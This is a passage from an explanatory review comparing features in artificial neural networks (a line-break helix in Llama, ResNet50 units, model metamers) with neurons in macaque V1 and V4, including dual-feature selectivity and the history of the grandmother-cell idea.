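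Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added a causal test in Llama 3.1 8B. They found a helix at layer 5, with 96.8% of the variance in three dimensions. Removing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

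When the team copied only the tidier helix into the original model, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other changes that the training made. The model evidently needs the helix to break lines well, but the helix's imperfect shape explains few of the mistakes.

It is less clear whether the rest of Haiku's mechanism is common. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looked for similar curves in other ordered quantities, including indentation, bracket depth and position in a table. It found clean one-dimensional curves, with features covering successive stretches, when a model could work out the quantity from the token itself. Quantities that depend on combining information from many tokens, such as indentation, gave more complicated shapes. This is puzzling because Haiku's character count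 also combines information from many tokens, yet it lies on a clean curve. For indentation, attention heads in Qwen3-4B rotated the representation 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models did. But no public autoencoder existed for Qwen3-4B, so the paper shows the orderly features and the strong rotation only in separate families of models.

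## Where the comparison with biological vision fails

Researchers describe network units with terms from physiology, such as "preferred stimulus" and "tuning curve", and the team that found Haiku's count features compared them with place cells. Researchers who make such comparisons usually assume that a neuron in the visual cortex is nearly silent until its pattern appears, then fires faster for closer matches. Recent recordings show that many cortical neurons don't behave this way. Other experiments show that networks respond almost identically to images that people would never confuse.

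### Neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from 453 neurons in area V1 of macaque monkeys and 394 in area V4. V1 is the primary visual cortex, which contains simple and complex cells. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to curved contours, textures and colours. In each session, a monkey looked at a fixed spot while 7,500 to 15,000 different images appeared for 120 milliseconds each.

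Even that many images is a small sample of what a neuron might respond to, so the team trained a model of each neuron, which they call a digital twin, on its recorded responses. Each twin combines activations from an image classifier using weights fitted to its neuron. The team tested the twins on images left out of training and kept a twin only if its predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. This left 443 V1 neurons (98%) and 205 V4 neurons (52%). They then used the twins to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

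To measure how selective the neurons were, the team calculated the skewness of these responses. They took the number of standard deviations by which each response differed from the neuron's average, cubed these numbers, and averaged the cubes. Suppose a neuron produces 10 spikes for one image in ten and none for the rest. Its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so out of every ten responses, one is 3 standard deviations above the average and nine are a third of a standard deviation below it. The skewness is (27 − 9/27)/10, or about 2.7. A neuron whose responses spread evenly above and below its average has a skewness of 0.

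The neurons formed a continuum, and the team used a skewness of 2 as a convenient dividing line. Most neurons fell below it, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. Neurons with low skewness tended to fire even when the screen was plain grey, so an image can lower their firing as well as raise it.

The team then looked for the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, after adjusting all the images to the same overall contrast. A neuron's lowest-ranked images resembled one another about as much as its highest-ranked images did, according to a similarity measure trained on human judgements. They should have had little in common if a low response only meant that the preferred feature was absent. In V1, for example, edges at one orientation might excite a neuron while a particular texture or stripe width suppressed it. Standard models don't explain this. A simulated simple cell responded least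 to its preferred pattern with the light and dark parts shifted, and the images that a simulated complex cell responded to least had little in common.

The firing rate of a neuron of this kind doesn't show how well the input matches one pattern independently of the other. Suppose the rate is 20 + 10A − 10B, where A and B measure how strongly the exciting and suppressing features are present, from 0 to 1. The rate is 30 when only the exciting feature is fully present and 10 when only the suppressing one is. It is 20 when both are fully present and when neither is present. The rate still varies by degree, but it measures the balance between the two matches.

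Karantzas and colleagues describe responses as varying approximately linearly between the two features. To test this, they scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images, and fitted a weighted sum of the two scores to the neuron's predicted responses. For V4 neurons with low skewness, this explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when they used random images as the reference points. Both features therefore matter, but "approximately linear" overstates the fit for the average neuron. Random variation in firing can't account for the other 77%, because the responses came from the twins, which always respond the same way to the same image. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to the similarity measure, which doesn't necessarily capture the properties a neuron responds to.

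### Do real neurons behave like their models?

The twins are deep networks, so findings about them may not hold for real neurons. Karantzas and colleagues checked the twins against recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. For neurons with low skewness, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to push the recorded firing below baseline. For the more selective neurons, the twins correctly predicted which image would draw the strongest response but not which would draw the weakest, as expected if most images leave these neurons nearly silent. Separately trained models also ranked the chosen images near the extremes, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, although all the models learned from the same recordings and could share errors.

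A reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* pointed out that the test images don't validate the twins' responses to the far larger set of photographs. The reviewer also worried that the twins failed to capture about half of the V4 neurons, and noted that physiologists already knew suppression can be selective. The team replied that they were trying to find a pattern that holds across neurons, areas and species, rather than make the best possible predictions. They had found the same pattern in three mouse visual areas.

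*A Tale of Two Tails* (2026) weakens the first two objections. For each V4 neuron they recorded in a monkey, Gondur, Stan and colleagues used a network model to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten images that should excite it most and the ten that should suppress it most. They then measured the neuron's responses to these and to hundreds of random images. For a typical neuron, the median response to the exciting images was higher than 98.5% of the responses to random images, while the median response to the suppressing images was higher than only 5.5%. The suppressing images also reduced firing below its level for a blank grey screen, so they weren't merely images without features.

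Neither team found a consistent relationship between the feature that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it. Two V4 neurons with similar preferred images usually have different suppressing images. Even a correctly identified preferred stimulus is therefore a poor guide to the rest of a neuron's behaviour.

### The half that a ReLU removes

Gondur and colleagues also compared the skewness of neurons with that of units in the image classifier ResNet50. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a later visual area than V4.

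| Neurons or units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| V1 neurons | 1.17 |
| V4 neurons | 0.87 |
| IT neurons | 0.69 |
| ResNet50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet50, late layer | 4.43 |

The units become more one-sided in deeper layers, but neurons in later visual areas do not. The ReLU explains part of the difference. If a unit's totals before the ReLU follow a bell curve centred on zero, their skewness is 0, and setting the negative half to zero raises it to about 1.6. For InceptionV1's curve unit 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases with exponentially distributed activations, the same calculation gives about 6.2. That unit's lowest totals came from curves facing the wrong way, so it computes something two-sided before the ReLU discards one side.

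Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet50's activations. The predictions were worse when they used the totals before the ReLU, even though those totals contain more information. Each total has a fixed pair of exciting and suppressing features, which usually doesn't match the neuron's. The one-sided units after the ReLU are easier to combine. For example, a model can imitate a neuron that curves excite and stripes suppress by giving a curve unit a positive weight and a stripe unit a negative one.

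The difference also affects how well a person can learn what a unit or neuron responds to. In one experiment, people guessed which of two images would produce the larger response in a model of a V4 neuron. They did best after seeing both exciting and suppressing images, while seeing only one kind helped little more than seeing none. For ResNet50 units, exciting images alone were as useful as both kinds. So the common practice of describing a unit by its strongest images suits these network units better than V4 neurons. However, the experiment used modelled neurons because real responses were too noisy for people to predict.

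Not all networks have one-sided coding, since the coordinates of a language model's hidden state, for example, can be negative.

### Grandmother cells and ambiguous images

A grandmother cell is a neuron that fires only for one particular person, which makes it the extreme case of a one-sided detector. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In it, a surgeon removes all the brain cells that represent a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

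The term "grandmother cell" became popular before people agreed on what it meant. Some used it for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother, and others for a cell that responds to any grandmother. It was also unclear whether the cell should respond to her voice or the smell of her house. Researchers also confused the idea with Konorski's gnostic units, a separate proposal that they associated with recordings of neurons responding to complex objects such as faces. A neuron that responds selectively to faces is not evidence that a single neuron represents one person.

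According to Barwich, neuroscientists mostly forgot the grandmother cell without ever disproving it. She considers it a failure because it blurred the differences between possible explanations of selective responses, which made the alternatives harder to see. The recordings from V1 and V4 don't disprove it either. Most neurons in those areas respond in a graded way to many images, but some are highly selective, and a cell for a particular person would more likely be found in a later area.

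Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015), in *Perception and Reality*, argue against feature detection as an account of vision. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the illumination and the fraction the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 30% of 100 units of light sends the eye the same amount as one that reflects 60% of 50 units, so the image alone can't show which surface is present. The same problem affects size, distance and movement. People's perceptions also differ from physical measurements. Two patches that send equal light to the eye can look very different in brightness, and a line's apparent length changes with its orientation.

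The usual response is that the brain infers the most probable cause of the image from experience. Purves and colleagues reply that the brain would need to know how often different surfaces and lighting conditions occur, which it has no way to measure. In their theory, evolution and learning rank visual qualities, such as lighter and darker, according to how often patterns occur in images and which responses help an animal survive.

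This argument is strongest against the idea that detecting features gives an animal an accurate description of the world. It is weaker against the claim that a neuron or a unit measures how well part of an image fits a pattern, because an image patch can contain the same arc whether it came from a wheel, a shadow or a drawing. According to the theory, neurons can still respond to recurring image patterns, but the purpose of those responses is not to recover physical facts.

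### What else gives the same activation?

An input can be arbitrarily far from a unit's own pattern and still give the unit the same dot product. For example, if the weights and the pattern are both (2, 1, −1), their dot product is 6. The vector (1, −2, 0) is at right angles to the weights, so adding ten times that vector to the pattern leaves the dot product at 6. The resulting input, (12, −19, −1), has a cosine of only 0.11 with the pattern.

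Inhibition between neurons could reduce this problem. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, simulated a layer in which each unit inhibits the others in proportion to the dot product of their weight vectors. Take two units with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and subtract a threshold of 0.1 from each. For the input (1, 0), only the first unit is active, at 0.9. Changing the input to (1, 1) would make no difference to an ordinary ReLU unit with the first weight vector. With inhibition, the second unit becomes active and the two settle where

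a₁ = 1 − 0.6a₂ − 0.1 and a₂ = 1.4 − 0.6a₁ − 0.1.

The first unit's activation drops to 0.19 and the second's rises to 1.19, so the first unit now responds much less to an input that has moved away from its pattern. Paiton and colleagues found that networks with this kind of inhibition were also harder to mislead with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Such inhibition is common in the visual system, but most image classifiers have no direct equivalent within a layer.

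Whole layers can also give nearly the same activations for very different inputs. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks as follows:

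1. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage of processing.
2. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage.
3. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network assigned both images to the same category.
4. They asked people to assign the result to one of 16 categories.

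Later stages receive only the matched activations, so their own activations match too. The team didn't require the two images to look identical to people, because a classifier may reasonably discard details that don't affect the category. But if it discards only details that people don't need for recognition, people should still recognise the object.

Metamers from early stages mostly looked like the original image, and people recognised them. People recognised metamers from later stages less often, and their accuracy for the last stages was close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories). Many of these last-stage images looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the originals. The pattern held for all ten standard image classifiers, and two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

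The team then tried to find changes to the image networks that would make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

| Change to the network | Effect on people's recognition |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Better at some middle stages, near chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | No detectable improvement |
| Adding random changes to training images | Little benefit compared with adversarial training |
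| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late-stage metamers remained harder than natural images |
| Smoothing before reducing resolution | Large improvement at middle stages, little at the end |

Adversarial training alters each training image in the way most likely to mislead the network, then trains the network to classify it correctly. Smoothing prevents fine stripes from turning into false coarse ones when a layer reduces the resolution. Both changes also make a network harder to mislead, but that doesn't seem to be why they make its metamers easier for people to recognise. A network with a first stage modelled on V1 was as hard to mislead as the one with smoothing, yet people found its metamers much harder to recognise.

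Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks, and those they did recognise tended to be ones that people recognised too. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from peculiarities of each network that the task doesn't require. People may have their own peculiarities, but nobody can measure a person's neural activity in enough detail to generate metamers from it. Feather and colleagues argue that such peculiarities aren't inevitable, since changes in training reduced them. That is reasonable for recognition systems in general, but it doesn't show that brains lack such peculiarities. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, so researchers can use it to study human perception without access to neural activity.

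These results limit what one can infer from a detector's behaviour on photographs. Even if a late unit responds strongly to every photograph of a dog, an image that looks like noise can produce almost the same activation in that unit and in every other unit of its layer. The unit's activation may therefore be a good measure of how dog-like a photograph is, but not of how dog-like images are in general. Curve units can fail in the opposite way, by responding quite differently to two curves that look identical to a person. Feather and colleagues tested networks available by 2023, so newer designs may do better.

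### Selective units that a network can do without

Even if a unit responds only to dogs, the network may not need it to recognise them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) measured each unit's selectivity for particular categories as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most and r is its average for all the others. A unit active for only one category scores 1, and one equally active for all of them scores 0. They then ablated units, fixing each one's activation so that it no longer varied with the input. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell when it was ablated.

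One possible reason is redundancy. If five units all respond to dogs, a network can lose one of them with little effect. Another is that later layers may give a selective unit small weights. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure of what a selective unit does. In a test with a thousand equally common categories, halving accuracy on one category lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

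*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But it also found that removing a single unit can seriously reduce accuracy on particular categories, and that selectivity helped predict this loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) penalised selectivity during training and reduced it by a factor of 2.5 in one network with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate.

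So networks can classify well without highly selective units, although some selective units do help classify particular categories. But these studies measured selectivity for categories, not for features in general. A curve unit would score low because wheels, cups and many other objects contain curves, yet later units use it to detect more complex shapes. Ablating a unit can show whether the network depends on it, but only if one measures the right effect.

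The suppressed responses of V4 neurons may also carry information that the brain doesn't use. Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise objects from the outputs of their modelled neurons. When they removed the suppressed half of each response, the classifier needed about 2.5 times as many modelled neurons to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet50's totals before the ReLU, the corresponding figure was 1.6. Suppression therefore carries a lot of information about objects, but recordings of responses alone can't show whether the monkey's brain uses it.

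### The case for networks as models of vision

The best evidence for networks as models of vision is that they can predict how real neurons will respond before anyone records them. Gondur and colleagues chose their exciting and suppressing images in advance, and V4 neurons responded largely as predicted. The experiment could easily have failed, because the images came from the extremes of half a million photographs, where a model that had learned only a neuron's average behaviour would probably be wrong.

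The two systems are also organised in some similar ways. Early layers of image classifiers better predict activity in V1, and later layers better predict activity in V4. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, images optimised for V1 contained small edges, while those for V4 contained curves two to three times as large. Still images optimised for a motion-sensitive area contained streaks that looked like movement. These results are more modest support, because the activity came from a model of brain responses and physiologists already knew about the preferences the experiment recovered.

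Graded tuning is the part of the analogy with the most support. Chang and Tsao, whose work Karantzas and colleagues discuss, found that face-selective neurons respond as linear projections onto about 50 shared axes of facial variation, which is the same arithmetic as a dot product with a concept direction. Both systems also have families of detectors that cover a range, such as V1 neurons and curve units with different preferred orientations. Some of this organisation is shared between animals, since images that strongly excited or suppressed neurons in one monkey often strongly affected neurons in the other.

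It is harder to conclude that a network and a brain perform the same computation. Researchers fit a separate set of weights to each neuron, so a successful prediction shows that the classifier's activations can be combined to predict that neuron's responses, but not that any single unit in the classifier behaves like it. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses better after adding a layer of weighted sums and ReLUs to recombine ResNet50's features.

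Measuring how accurately a model predicts neural responses to natural images also doesn't test its invariances. Three of the networks Feather and colleagues tested ranked among the top four at the time on a standard benchmark for predicting neural responses, yet people couldn't recognise those networks' late-stage metamers. Across 26 image networks, the team found no significant relationship between how well a network predicted neural responses and how recognisable its metamers were, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

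Suppose, for example, that two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in natural images. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ and a model that computes 2x₁ then agree on every photograph, but for an artificial image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the neuron's response is 0 and the model's is 2. Researchers could look for such differences by generating metamers for a neuron's digital twin and showing them to the animal. If the twin correctly models both what excites the neuron and what doesn't affect it, the neuron should respond equally to the original image and its metamer, however different they look.
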